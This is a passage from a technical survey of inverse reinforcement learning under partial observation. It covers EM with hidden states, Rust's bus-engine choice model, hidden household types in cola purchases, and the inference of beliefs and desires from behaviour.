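$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\Big[\sum_Y\log\sum_Z P(Y,Z\mid\theta)+\log P(\theta)\Big].$$

MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable value given the data and the prior. To shorten the sum over $Z$, the learner searches forwards and backwards from the sightings and keeps only completions that could connect them. The prior can break a tie between rewards that fit equally well. In the earlier junction example, a learner with a prior favouring left turns would select $w=2.18$ over $-2.18$, but only because the designer had already assumed the driver likes turning left.

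Suresh and Doshi recorded a person sorting onions 12 times while passers-by sometimes blocked the camera. They had a robot arm sort 50 artificial onions with each learned policy. With their method, 23 of the 25 onions the robot put in the bin were blemished, compared with 16 of 26 for EM. Their method also learned more than ten times faster than EM, although EM had been slightly faster on a small grid. Only their method had a prior over the weights, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from replacing EM.

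### Listening to a patroller behind a wall

So far, the learner has seen the demonstrator either perfectly or not at all, but sensors often give a noisy view. In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues predicted where people would walk from noisy video, treating a walker's true position as hidden and the tracker's output as evidence of it. This was an early version of IRL with hidden states, but according to *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, it did not use the learned model to improve the estimated positions. For example, if the model has learned that people keep to the pavement, a reading that places someone just off it is probably an error, and the learner should correct it before refitting the reward.

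*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) added this feedback and applied it to the sound of a patroller's motors. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the sound of a robot four metres away is a quarter as intense as that of one two metres away. A single reading suggests how far away the robot is but not what it is doing, so Shahryari and Doshi use how the intensity changes during each time step. If the robot moves at a constant speed, the intensity follows a curve of the form $k/(at^2+bt+c)$, which rises as the robot approaches.

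An observation model gives the probability of each sound $o_t$ for each state and action. The E-step combines it with the current policy to find the probability of a path:

$$P(\tau\mid o)\propto P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Two hallways at the same distance may sound identical, but a robot that was in one of them two seconds ago cannot have reached the other. The formula accounts for this through $P(\tau)$, but a simpler method that picks the most likely state for each sound separately does not. In tests with physical robots, the learner reached its goal in seven of ten attempts with the full method, four of ten with the simpler method, and one of ten when it set off at a random time. Ten attempts per method are too few to establish that the full method is better than the simpler one, but the full method also did better in simulations as the noise increased.

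Shahryari and Doshi maximize the joint entropy of the paths and the sounds. In principle, this gives extra credit to paths that produce unpredictable sounds, much as plain entropy rewarded an agent for entering unpredictable states. Uncertain maximum entropy avoids the problem by maximizing the entropy of the paths alone. For a path $X$ and an observation $\omega$, it requires

$$\sum_X P(X)f(X)=\sum_\omega\tilde P(\omega)\sum_X P(X\mid\omega)f(X),\qquad P(X\mid\omega)=\frac{P(\omega\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(\omega)}.$$

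The ball-sorting constraint is a special case in which $\omega$ is the visible part of $X$, recorded without error. As before, the right-hand side depends on the model, so the learner uses EM.

In these examples, the learner needs an accurate observation model from the start. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* describes a way to refine one during learning. Bogert and Doshi simulated a robot arm sorting onions, beginning with recordings in which the learner knew the arm's true state. They then added other onions, a mirror and a person who sometimes blocked the view. When the arm was out of direct view, the learner could infer its state from reflections, and it gradually learned what each reflection meant. When the learner had reasonable estimates of which sightings came from the arm, its error was very low after four trajectories. The error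 stayed higher when the learner treated every possible source as equally likely.

### What the learner must know in advance

| Method | How the demonstrator can move | How the sensors behave | What is out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping hidden states | Known | Sightings assumed exact | A fixed set of places |
| EM with sampling, all at once or incremental | Known | Sightings assumed exact | Which places and time steps |
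| Linear equations | Known | Sightings assumed exact | Where each gap starts and ends |
| Marginal MAP | Known | Known error rates | Which time steps |
| Noisy sound and uncertain maximum entropy | Known | Known error rates | Included in the sensor model |
| Refining the sensor model | Known | Rough model from controlled recordings | Learned partly from indirect sightings |

Every method in the table needs the transition model, because it determines which hidden paths can connect two sightings. If the model overstates a patroller's speed, the learner will place the turning point too far away and fit a reward for turning there. Bogert, Gui and Doshi, who introduced uncertain maximum entropy for IRL in 2022, left it to future work to learn the transition and observation models from data.

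More of the same data may not make up for a poor sensor. Bogert and Kothe tested uncertain maximum entropy on thousands of random problems with ten possible outcomes. Even with unlimited data from an imperfect sensor, the method recovered the true distribution almost exactly in only about 57% of cases. Adding a second sensor with different errors greatly reduced the average error.

Researchers still use EM for IRL in 2026, for example to infer when a demonstrator switches between intentions. Other recent work, including *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has shifted from movements the learner did not see to information that only the demonstrator had.

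### When the demonstrator chooses the hidden route

A gap in the record can be evidence. Suppose a patrolling robot can return through a covered passage, where the learner can't see it, or across an open yard, where the learner can. In ten rounds, the learner sees the robot in the yard four times and doesn't see it the other six. If the learner discards those six rounds, it concludes that the robot never uses the passage. EM gives the same wrong result if the model doesn't link being out of sight to the passage. Each iteration multiplies the estimated probability that the robot takes the passage by 0.6, so any starting estimate below 1 shrinks to zero.

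If the learner knows that only the passage is hidden, it correctly estimates $p=0.6$. If the camera also misses 20% of yard crossings, the probability of not seeing the robot is $p+0.2(1-p)$, and setting this equal to 0.6 gives $p=0.5$. The learner therefore needs to know why the robot was out of sight to estimate $p$ correctly. Bogert and Doshi's sampler uses the map to place an unseen robot only in hidden places. Suresh and Doshi's method doesn't link being unseen to location, which is reasonable when passers-by block the camera at random.

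Bogert, Gui and Doshi tested this in a simulation of a fugitive with a hidden tracking device. A radio tower picks up the device's signals but often misses those sent from behind a mountain range. Their method, uncertain maximum entropy, treats "no signal received" as an observation whose probability depends on where the fugitive is. It learned an accurate reward with both low and high sensor noise. Discarding the missed signals, or filling them in as ordinary missing data, led to errors that persisted even with more trajectories.

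The fugitive in this simulation did not know about the tracker. A fugitive who did might go behind the mountains to avoid it, and the learner could estimate the route correctly but misunderstand the reason. Suppose the reward has a weight $\theta_M$ for being behind the mountains and $\theta_H$ for being hidden from the tower. If the two features always occur together, each step spent there adds $\theta_M+\theta_H$ to the total reward. The data can then determine only the sum of the weights, so the learner cannot distinguish a fugitive who likes mountains from one who dislikes being tracked.

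Moving the tower could help distinguish between the two explanations if the fugitive knows where it is. If she still goes behind the mountains when the tower has a clear view of that area, she probably has another reason to be there. If she doesn't know that the tower has moved, she will behave as before, and the learner may wrongly conclude that hiding was never her aim. She might also find the tracker and switch it off, which would make the observation model wrong because the missing signals would depend on what she knew and not on where she was.

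## Bus repairs and cola purchases

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and every month he decided which buses should get a new engine. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used those decisions to infer what Zurcher thought it cost to keep an old engine running. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual engineering problem, which starts with known costs and derives the best time to replace a machine. Ng and Russell's paper on IRL came 13 years later. Rust assumed from the start that Zurcher knew more than Rust did.

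Rust had monthly odometer readings and a record of every engine replacement. He concentrated on the company's 104 newest buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions. Zurcher replaced one engine after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300, although the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage if mileage were all that mattered.

Rust attributed differences between Zurcher's predicted and actual decisions to information that Zurcher had and the researcher lacked. A component might have failed that month, or a driver might have reported that the bus was running smoothly. The service bays might all have been full, which would make it a bad time to replace an engine. Rust objected to adding a random error to the predicted decision, as a statistician might, because it would make the model inconsistent. Zurcher would be assumed both to optimize and to depart from the optimum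 at random.

In Rust's model, Zurcher's reward for a month is

$$-c(x)+\varepsilon(\text{keep})\quad\text{or}\quad -R-c(0)+\varepsilon(\text{replace}),$$

where $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement, $c(x)$ is the operating cost, $R$ is the cost of an engine, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the private shocks. The operating cost includes the breakdowns that one would expect at a given mileage, so the shocks only have to cover surprises.

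### Deriving the softmax policy

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, excluding the current shock $\varepsilon(a)$. Zurcher picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The researcher can only work out the probability of each choice, even though Zurcher isn't choosing at random.

Rust extended Daniel McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices and assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With a mean of zero and the scale set to one, the probability that a shock is below $e$ is

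$$F(e)=\exp\big(-e^{-(e+\kappa)}\big),$$

where $\kappa\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. Action $a$ wins if every other action $b$ has a shock below $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)-Q(s,b)$. Substituting $t=e^{-(\varepsilon(a)+\kappa)}$ turns the density of $\varepsilon(a)$ into $e^{-t}$ and the probability of beating $b$ into $\exp(-t\,e^{Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)})$. Multiplying these together and integrating over $t$ gives

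$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int_0^\infty\exp\Big(-t\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)}\Big)dt=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

where the sum now includes $a$ itself. This is the softmax policy.

The researcher also needs the value that Zurcher expects from a state before he sees the shocks. The best total is below $m$ only if every option is, which has probability

$$\prod_b F\big(m-Q(s,b)\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-(m+\kappa)}\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}\Big).$$

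This is the same Gumbel distribution moved up by $\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$, so its mean is

$$V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

If next month's shocks are drawn independently of this month's, the value of an action is $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. The equations for $Q$, $V$ and $\pi$ then form the same soft Bellman recursion that Ziebart and colleagues derived by maximizing causal entropy over policies that match the demonstrator's features. Rust derived it by assuming that the demonstrator always picks the best option and knows something the researcher doesn't.

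### Private rewards or random choices

The derivation also gives a meaning to the entropy. The best total has the same distribution whichever action wins, so its average is $V(s)$ in every case. The average shock to a chosen action is therefore $V(s)-Q(s,a)=-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the same formula with Euler's constant added, because they do not shift the shocks to a mean of zero. Averaging over the actions gives

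$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big(-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big),$$

which is the entropy of the policy. For two options worth 2 and 0, the numbers are:

| Option | Value without the shock | How often chosen | Average shock when chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Worse | 0 | 12% | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The person picks the "worse" option only when private information makes it the better one. On average the shocks add 0.37 to her reward, which is the entropy of an 88/12 split.

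*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey by Pranjal Rawat and Rust, contrasts this with the usual reading in machine learning, where the agent randomizes and the entropy term is a direct preference for doing so. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care how random their own policy is. In a third reading, which they credit to Matejka and McKay (2015), finding out which option is better takes effort, and the entropy term measures that effort. A fourth reading is that the random choices are mistakes.

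The readings predict the same choices, so observing more of those choices cannot show which reading is right. But the readings have different implications for whether to interfere. Suppose someone makes the person take the better option every time. If her choices of the other option were mistakes, her average reward rises from 1.76 to 2. If they reflected private information, it falls from 2.13 to 2.

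### What the mileage cost

An observer can infer costs from choices only relative to the size of the shocks. For the newer models among the 104 buses, Rust estimated that a replacement cost 11.7 units, where one unit is the scale of the Gumbel distribution. The company's figure was $9,499, so a unit is worth about $810. Every extra 5,000 miles on an engine therefore added about $4 to its monthly operating cost, and the standard deviation of a private shock was about $1,040. At 200,000 miles, the extra operating cost was only about $160 a month. Mileage still mattered because Zurcher would pay that cost every month, whereas each shock lasted only one month.

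These figures assume that he looked far ahead. Rust also fitted a myopic model, in which only the current month counts, and it implies that 5,000 miles added about $126 a month. Over 3,864 decisions, the log-likelihoods of the two models differ by 2.4 in favour of the forward-looking model (p = 0.03). The evidence was slightly weaker for the older buses (p = 0.05). *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication that corrected discrepancies in the data processing, found modestly different estimates and essentially the same p-values. The data therefore give some support to the assumption that he planned ahead, but the estimated cost of a mile depends heavily on it.

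### When the private information persists

Rust's derivation depends on what he called conditional independence:

$$p(s',\varepsilon'\mid s,\varepsilon,a)=q(\varepsilon'\mid s')\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

Given next month's state, this month's shock provides no further information about next month's shock. This month's shock also affects next month's state only through the action it leads to. If a component fails in March and Zurcher patches it, the bus must be no more likely to have trouble in April than any other bus with the same mileage. Rust admitted that this is a strong assumption. Without it, Zurcher would use the current shock to forecast later ones, $Q$ would depend on $\varepsilon$, and the simple formulas would no longer hold. Rawat and Rust say that methods for persistent shocks exist but still need a lot of computation.

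A referee pointed out a related problem. A shortage of service bays would delay work on several buses at once, so their shocks would not be independent of one another. Rust thought this mattered less than persistence over time.

Persistent differences between engines can reverse the apparent effect of mileage. Suppose half the engines are weak and Zurcher knows which ones. Each month he replaces a weak engine with probability 10% and a sound one with probability 2%, whatever the mileage. In the first month he replaces 6% of all the engines. After two years most of the weak engines are gone, and he replaces only 2.9% of the original engines that remain. A learner who sees only mileage and replacements would conclude that engines become cheaper to keep as they age.

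Rust could see some of the lasting differences between buses. He knew the make and year of every bus, and when he tested whether newer and older models had the same costs and monthly mileage, he found clear evidence that they did not, so he estimated the two groups separately. The learner cannot directly separate buses by a difference that isn't in the records.

### Habit or taste

Two hypothetical households buy cola every week. One picks Coke nine times out of ten and the other picks Pepsi nine times out of ten, and neither is affected by what it bought last. Across both households, half of all purchases are Coke and 82% repeat the previous brand. A learner that assumes the households have the same preferences can fit both facts with a household that likes the brands equally and gets a reward $\eta$ for repeating its last choice. Setting $e^\eta/(1+e^\eta)=0.82$ gives $\eta\approx1.5$,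 a strong habit that neither household has. If each household always bought its favourite, the fitted $\eta$ would be infinite.

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives the standard account of this confusion. In true state dependence, an experience changes later behaviour, so an otherwise identical person without the experience would act differently. In spurious state dependence, the experience only reveals a lasting difference between people that already existed, which economists call unobserved heterogeneity.

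Heckman illustrates this with people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball could stand for being in work. If each person's urn has a different fixed mix of colours, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again, even though their draws don't change the mix. Past draws do affect later ones if everyone starts with the same mix and adds a red ball after each red draw.

The two explanations predict different effects from a temporary policy. Suppose Pepsi gives households that last bought Coke a free bottle that replaces that week's purchase. If the habit is real, 82% of them buy Pepsi the following week and about 70% the week after. If the persistence comes from taste, 18% buy Pepsi the following week, the same as without the gift. Heckman describes a similar disagreement about unemployment. Phelps argued in 1972 that short-term measures against unemployment have lasting benefits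 because they keep people from losing work experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed in 1974 that people simply differ in how prone they are to unemployment, which implies that such measures have no lasting benefit.

Heckman's data on married women's employment showed both effects. Earlier employment raised the chance of later employment for women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for general kinds of heterogeneity. The effect was weak for younger women. Estimates that controlled poorly for heterogeneity greatly exaggerated the effect.

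### Sorting people into hidden types

The usual remedy is to assume a small number of types, each with its own reward, and to treat each person's type as a hidden variable. A person's type stays the same throughout their record, whereas the hidden grip could change with every ball when the ball-sorting robot used EM.

Let $\lambda_m$ be the share of people who belong to type $m$, and let $\pi_m$ be the softmax policy for that type's reward weights $\theta_m$. The E-step computes the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $m$:

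$$q_i(m)=\frac{\lambda_m\prod_t\pi_m(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\sum_k\lambda_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}.$$

The M-step sets each $\lambda_m$ to the average of $q_i(m)$ over all people. It then refits each type's reward to everyone's choices, weighting person $i$'s record by $q_i(m)$.

Suppose the current estimates describe two equally common types of household, one that buys Coke 70% of the time and one that buys it 30% of the time. After one Coke purchase, a household has a 70% chance of being the first type. After four Cokes and one Pepsi, the chance is $1/(1+(3/7)^3)$, or 93%. After 16 Cokes and four Pepsis, it is more than 99.99%. A long record can therefore identify a household's type with near certainty, even though each purchase is weak evidence.

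With several types, the M-step is expensive because the learner has to solve a separate MDP for each type every time it tries new weights. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) avoided much of this work by combining EM with an idea from Hotz and Miller (1993). If the learner already has an estimate of a type's choice probabilities, it can use them to predict that type's future behaviour. With linear rewards, this gives

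$$Q_m(s,a)=\theta_m^\top R_m(s,a)+G_m(s,a).$$

Here $R_m$ is the expected discounted total of the features, and $G_m$ is the expected discounted total of the future private shocks. The learner calculates $G_m$ by adding up $-\log\pi_m$ over the future steps. Neither total depends on the weights the learner is trying out, so the learner can calculate both once per round by solving linear equations.

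*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman et al., 2011) introduced a very similar method in IRL the same year. The method assumes that each trajectory comes from one of several intentions, each with its own reward, and applies the same two steps to trajectories instead of people. For example, it could separate the taxi trips of drivers in a hurry from those of drivers who avoid difficult turns. But because it labels each trajectory separately, it doesn't use the fact that several trips came from the same driver. An economist with the same data would normally give each driver one label, based on all of that driver's trips.

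### What repeated observation adds

More households cannot make up for very short records. A million households observed once would show that half of purchases are Coke, which fits any number of explanations. With two purchases each, the learner would also know that 82% are repeats, and the habit and taste explanations still fit equally well. The third purchase separates them:

| Previous two purchases | Chance that the next is Coke, if habit | Chance that the next is Coke, if taste |
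|---|---|---|
| Coke, then Coke | 82% | 89% |
| Pepsi, then Coke | 82% | 50% |

If the persistence comes from habit, only the last purchase affects the next one, whereas if it comes from taste, the purchase before that is further evidence about the household's type. This test assumes that a habit depends only on the last purchase, because a habit built up over several weeks could produce results similar to those from taste.

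Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) gave general conditions for recovering hidden types without assuming a particular formula for their choices. In a simple case without habits, three periods of data can be enough if observed conditions such as prices take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently. Six periods can be enough if the habit depends only on the last choice and the choice rules stay the same over time. Hu and Shum (2012) allowed the hidden variable itself to change over time. Provided that this variable affects the observed data strongly enough, their method needs four periods if the process is stable and five if it is not.

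These results identify how each type behaves and how common it is, but not the types' rewards. Even when the learner knows each type's policy exactly, more than one reward is consistent with that policy. The researcher still has to restrict the form of the reward or fix the value of some action.

### Cola in London

Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, applied a faster version of the mixture method to real cola purchases. The time needed to solve the equations for every type had limited such models. The researchers proved that, with linear rewards, running a few steps of an equation solver in each round leads to the same final estimates as solving the equations fully. In simulations with three hidden types of firm, the typical error in a parameter was about 0.03 to 0.05.

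The purchase data cover 75,559 shopping trips by London households from 2015 to 2019. Households chose between regular, diet and sugar-free versions of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, with all other brands grouped together, and 71% of purchases repeated the previous choice. For a household of type $m$, the reward for buying product $a$ at price $p_a$ after last buying $a_{-1}$ is

$$g_{m,a}+\alpha_m p_a+\eta_m\mathbf 1\{a=a_{-1}\}+\varepsilon(a).$$

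The terms are the type's taste for the product, its response to the price, its reward for repeating a purchase, and a private shock. Each type can therefore have both tastes and a habit. The model has 546,875 states, counting the possible prices of all seven products. Chen and colleagues estimated it with one to ten types for each of three income groups, and estimating ten types took about five minutes on average. The price responses mostly stabilized at around five types, so the main results use five.

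Leaving out the types made households look much less sensitive to prices. With one type, the model for low-income households predicts that a permanent 1% rise in the price of regular Pepsi reduces its share of purchases by 0.59%. With five types, the reduction is 2.85%. The immediate response to a temporary rise is 0.13% with one type and 0.80% with five. Across the products and income groups, the one-type model understated price responses by up to about 85%, though the long-run figure for diet Coca-Cola in the low-income group barely changed. Chen and colleagues explain that in the one-type model, households seem "locked into their habitual brand", as the two households with different favourites did.

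They also predicted the effect of a tax of 25p per litre on regular Coca-Cola and Pepsi. They measured the loss to households as the one-time payment that would leave them as well off as before the tax:

| Income group | Average loss, one type | Average loss, five types |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about £0.58 | £5.98 |
| Middle | about £0.69 | £3.47 |
| High | about £0.42 | £3.68 |

The one-type model misses about 90% of the loss to low-income households. A single type, which makes up about a quarter of these households, bears 95% of their total loss, at about £23 per household. The one-type model would spread the loss over everyone.

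The 85% and 90% figures compare two models, because nobody knows the households' true price responses. Beyond three types, the estimated loss rises and falls as Chen and colleagues add more, and the confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the exact size of the correction is uncertain. An earlier study of Britain's actual levy on sugary drinks found an average loss of £4.94, similar to the five-type estimates.

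The model also assumes that every household buys some kind of cola every nine days. Households in the model can therefore avoid the tax by switching products but not by drinking less cola, which could distort both the price responses and the estimated losses. Britain introduced its levy in 2018, in the middle of the period the data cover, so the predictions could be tested against what households did next. Rawat and Rust cite two similar tests in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond.

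Another assumption is that each household keeps the same type for all five years. Heckman found that this kind of assumption failed for married women's employment, where unmeasured differences between women faded over time. He compares this to replacing some of the balls in each urn at random after every draw. Allowing for such drift can change the conclusions a lot. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports that when Hyslop (1999) added errors that persist for a while and then fade, permanent differences between women became much less important.

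Information can also change a household's type. Suppose a household always buys regular Coca-Cola until a doctor diagnoses one of its members with diabetes, and then always buys the diet version. Its purchase record has one long run of each product. A model with fixed types would attribute this record to a very strong habit and a roughly equal liking for the two products, even though the household switched because it learned of the diagnosis.

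## A student looking for a food truck

The household in the cola example happened to learn of a diagnosis. People also make trips to find things out, and a learner that ignores what they knew beforehand may infer that they enjoy the trips for their own sake.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied how people interpret such trips. In their example, a hungry student is on a campus where three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From her office she can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. She walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this walk conclude that she wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck never appears.

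### The price of a look

Suppose the student is standing next to the Korean truck, which is worth 5 to her. The truck round the corner, one leg of walking away, is either her favourite, worth 10, or one she doesn't want, worth 0. She thinks the two are equally likely, and each leg she walks subtracts 1 from her reward. If she looks and finds her favourite, she gets $10-1=9$. If not, she walks back and gets $5-2=3$. Looking is worth 6 on average and eating at once is worth 5, so she looks. If she couldn't come back, going to the hidden truck would be worth only 4 on average.

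When the unwanted truck is there, the record shows the student walking two legs and ending up where she started. A learner that assumes she already knew what was round the corner counts this detour as a waste of 2 units. If it compares only these two routes, its softmax policy gives the detour a probability of $1/(1+e^2)$, or 12%.

If students make the detour on nine such days out of ten, extra noise can't explain it, because noise never makes the worse of two routes the more likely one. The learner can match the data by giving the corner its own reward $c$, which requires $c-2=\log9$, so $c\approx4.2$. It then mistakes information-gathering for a liking for the corner. The fitted model predicts that students will keep walking there after the trucks start posting their locations online, when real students would stop.

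### Inferring belief and reward together

Baker and colleagues model the student as solving a POMDP. Her belief $b_t(y)$ is the probability she gives to each arrangement $y$ of the trucks. At position $x_t$ she sees whatever is in her line of sight, $o_t$, and updates:

$$b_t(y)\propto P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\,b_{t-1}(y).$$

She then picks an action with a softmax policy based on its value given this belief. The learner can see the map, the trucks and her path, but not her starting belief $b_0$, her reward $r$ or her observations. It sums over the observations and infers the other two jointly:

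$$P(b_0,r\mid x_{1:T},y)\propto P(b_0)\,P(r)\sum_{o_{1:T}}\prod_t P(o_t\mid x_t,y)\,\pi(a_t\mid x_t,b_t,r).$$

To see how this leads the observer to infer a favourite that was never there, suppose there are three equally likely hypotheses. The student's favourite is Mexican (worth 10, with Lebanese worth 0), Lebanese (worth 10, with Mexican worth 0), or Korean (with both others worth 0). Korean is worth 5 in every case. She starts out thinking the hidden truck is equally likely to be Mexican or Lebanese. She goes to look with probability 73% under either of the first two hypotheses and 12% under the third. After she sees the Lebanese truck, she turns back with probability 98% if she doesn't want it and 0.2% if it is her favourite.

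| Favourite | After she goes to look | After she turns back | After she turns back, if the learner assumes she knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 46% | 86% | 49.5% |
| Lebanese | 46% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Korean | 8% | 14% | 49.5% |

The learner in the last column can't tell a student who loves Mexican food from one who loves Korean food, because neither would have had a reason to look.

This example fixed the student's starting belief. When the learner has to infer that belief as well, a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. If she thinks her favourite truck is there with probability $p$ and it is worth $H$, looking is worth $3+p(H-4)$. A student who is 80% sure of finding a truck worth 7 and a student who is 12% sure of finding one worth 24 both value looking at 5.4. Baker and colleagues call the inference "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason. Their model handles this with a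 prior over a grid of possible beliefs and rewards.

### How well the model matches people

In the 2011 experiment, participants watched animations that varied the buildings, the student's path and whether a truck stood in the far spot. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what she had expected to find there when she set off. The analysis used ratings from 16 people at MIT on 54 animations that ended with the student eating. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desire and 0.76 for belief. When Baker and colleagues stopped the simulated student from updating her belief, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.39.

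Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the model with more alternatives. Their first experiment has the same design and number of participants as the 2011 experiment, so it is apparently a fuller analysis of the same ratings and not a replication. It covers 73 animations, including some that stopped halfway.

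Their second experiment turned the problem round. Participants knew that a man preferred food cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. They saw his path but not the carts, and had to work out which cart stood where. In one case he looks at the north spot, goes on to the west spot, and returns to eat at the north one without checking the east. The only consistent explanation is that B is in the north, A is in the west but closed, and C is in the east. The analysis included 176 people recruited online, who judged 19 paths. These are the correlations with people's average judgments, measured on scenarios held out from the fitting:

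| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Simple motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second experiment is the stronger evidence because the model predicted a new kind of judgment from many more people. In the first experiment, the 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's ratings. The motion cues also predicted beliefs as well as the full model, although they needed ten weights fitted to the ratings.

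A model in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) also infers that the student's favourite is the missing Mexican truck. But all these comparisons measure only agreement with human observers. The student in the experiments is an animated triangle with no actual favourite food, so they can't show whether people, or the model, would be right about a real student.

### Demonstrators with a mistaken model of the world

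The student reasons correctly from what she sees, but an animal in an experiment may be wrong about how the task works. Inverse rational control assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally under its own assumptions $\theta$ about the world, which may differ from the true parameters $\phi$. The learner infers these assumptions along with the rewards and costs.

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tried this on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether it is there. Pressing a button opens a box and gives a reward of −0.3, while food gives a reward of 1. The learner sees the lights and the actions, but not the animal's belief about each box, which also drifts a little at random. It fits $\theta$ by EM, with the animal's sequence of beliefs as the hidden variable.

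The simulated animal believed that food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 per step and disappeared with probability 0.1, but the true probabilities were 0.15 and 0.05. After it empties the box, with no hints from the light, its belief that food is back rises to 20% after one step and 34% after two. If it presses as soon as this belief exceeds the penalty of 0.3 for pressing, it presses at the second step. An animal with the correct rates would have a belief of only 27% by then, but it would press at the same step if its penalty were 0.25. A learner that sees only the timing therefore can't distinguish mistaken beliefs from a lower penalty for pressing.

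Something similar happened in the full simulation, where the estimates after 5,000 time steps were close to the truth but not exact. The fitted animal was too optimistic about food, but an overestimated penalty for pressing the button made up for it. An animal simulated with the fitted values chose actions and waited between them much as the original had. Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink the error. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), Wu and other colleagues applied the method to simulated brain activity as well as behaviour, and again recovered the simulated agents' assumptions and rewards.

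In the feeding task, the learner saw the same lights as the animal. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its task comes from experiments in which an animal steers through a virtual landscape to a "firefly" that blinks once and vanishes. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to use the movement of the ground to judge how far it has travelled. The learner knows the animal's position, which the animal itself doesn't know, but can't observe the noise in the animal's perception.

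The E-step therefore samples 50 possible histories of observations and beliefs that fit the recorded path. The M-step chooses $\theta$ to maximize the average over these samples of

$$\sum_t\big[\log O(o_t\mid s_t;\theta)+\log\pi(a_t\mid b_t;\theta)\big].$$

The first term measures how well the imagined observations fit the assumed noise in perception, and the second measures how well the actions fit the resulting beliefs. Evaluating the second term requires the best policy for every possible $\theta$, so Kwon and colleagues first train one neural network to act well under any $\theta$. In *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, an interview by Cashin-Garbutt (2021), Pitkow describes giving the animal's test to a whole family of artificial agents and asking which one best matches the animal.

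The method accurately recovered the agent's parameters from 500 simulated trials. But the agent came from the same family that the learner was searching, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reported the first application to real animals. The fitted model captured how monkeys steered with a joystick and implied that they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. Nobody knows a monkey's true reward, so this can't be checked directly. A monkey might also put less effort into side targets because it finds its position harder to judge after a turn, and the conclusion depends on the model having separated that effect from a difference in value.

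### Temptation as another explanation

Even someone with correct beliefs may plan badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who can have false beliefs and can change their minds predictably as a reward gets closer. The model uses hyperbolic discounting, which in a simple form gives a reward $R$ that is $d$ steps away a value of $R/(1+d)$.

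Suppose a student sets out for a salad bar, worth 10 and five steps away. Her route passes a doughnut shop, worth 6 and three steps away. At the start, the salad is worth $10/6\approx1.7$ to her and the doughnut $6/4=1.5$, so she heads for the salad. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the salad $10/3\approx3.3$, so she goes in. A learner that assumes consistent planning would conclude that she prefers doughnuts.

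That conclusion looks doubtful if there was a nearer doughnut shop in the other direction, because someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. But she may not have known about the nearer shop. Evans and colleagues' model can weigh temptation against ignorance, and people in their experiment also explained such choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. However, this flexibility allows more explanations of a single walk, with different rewards.

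### Any reward fits some planner

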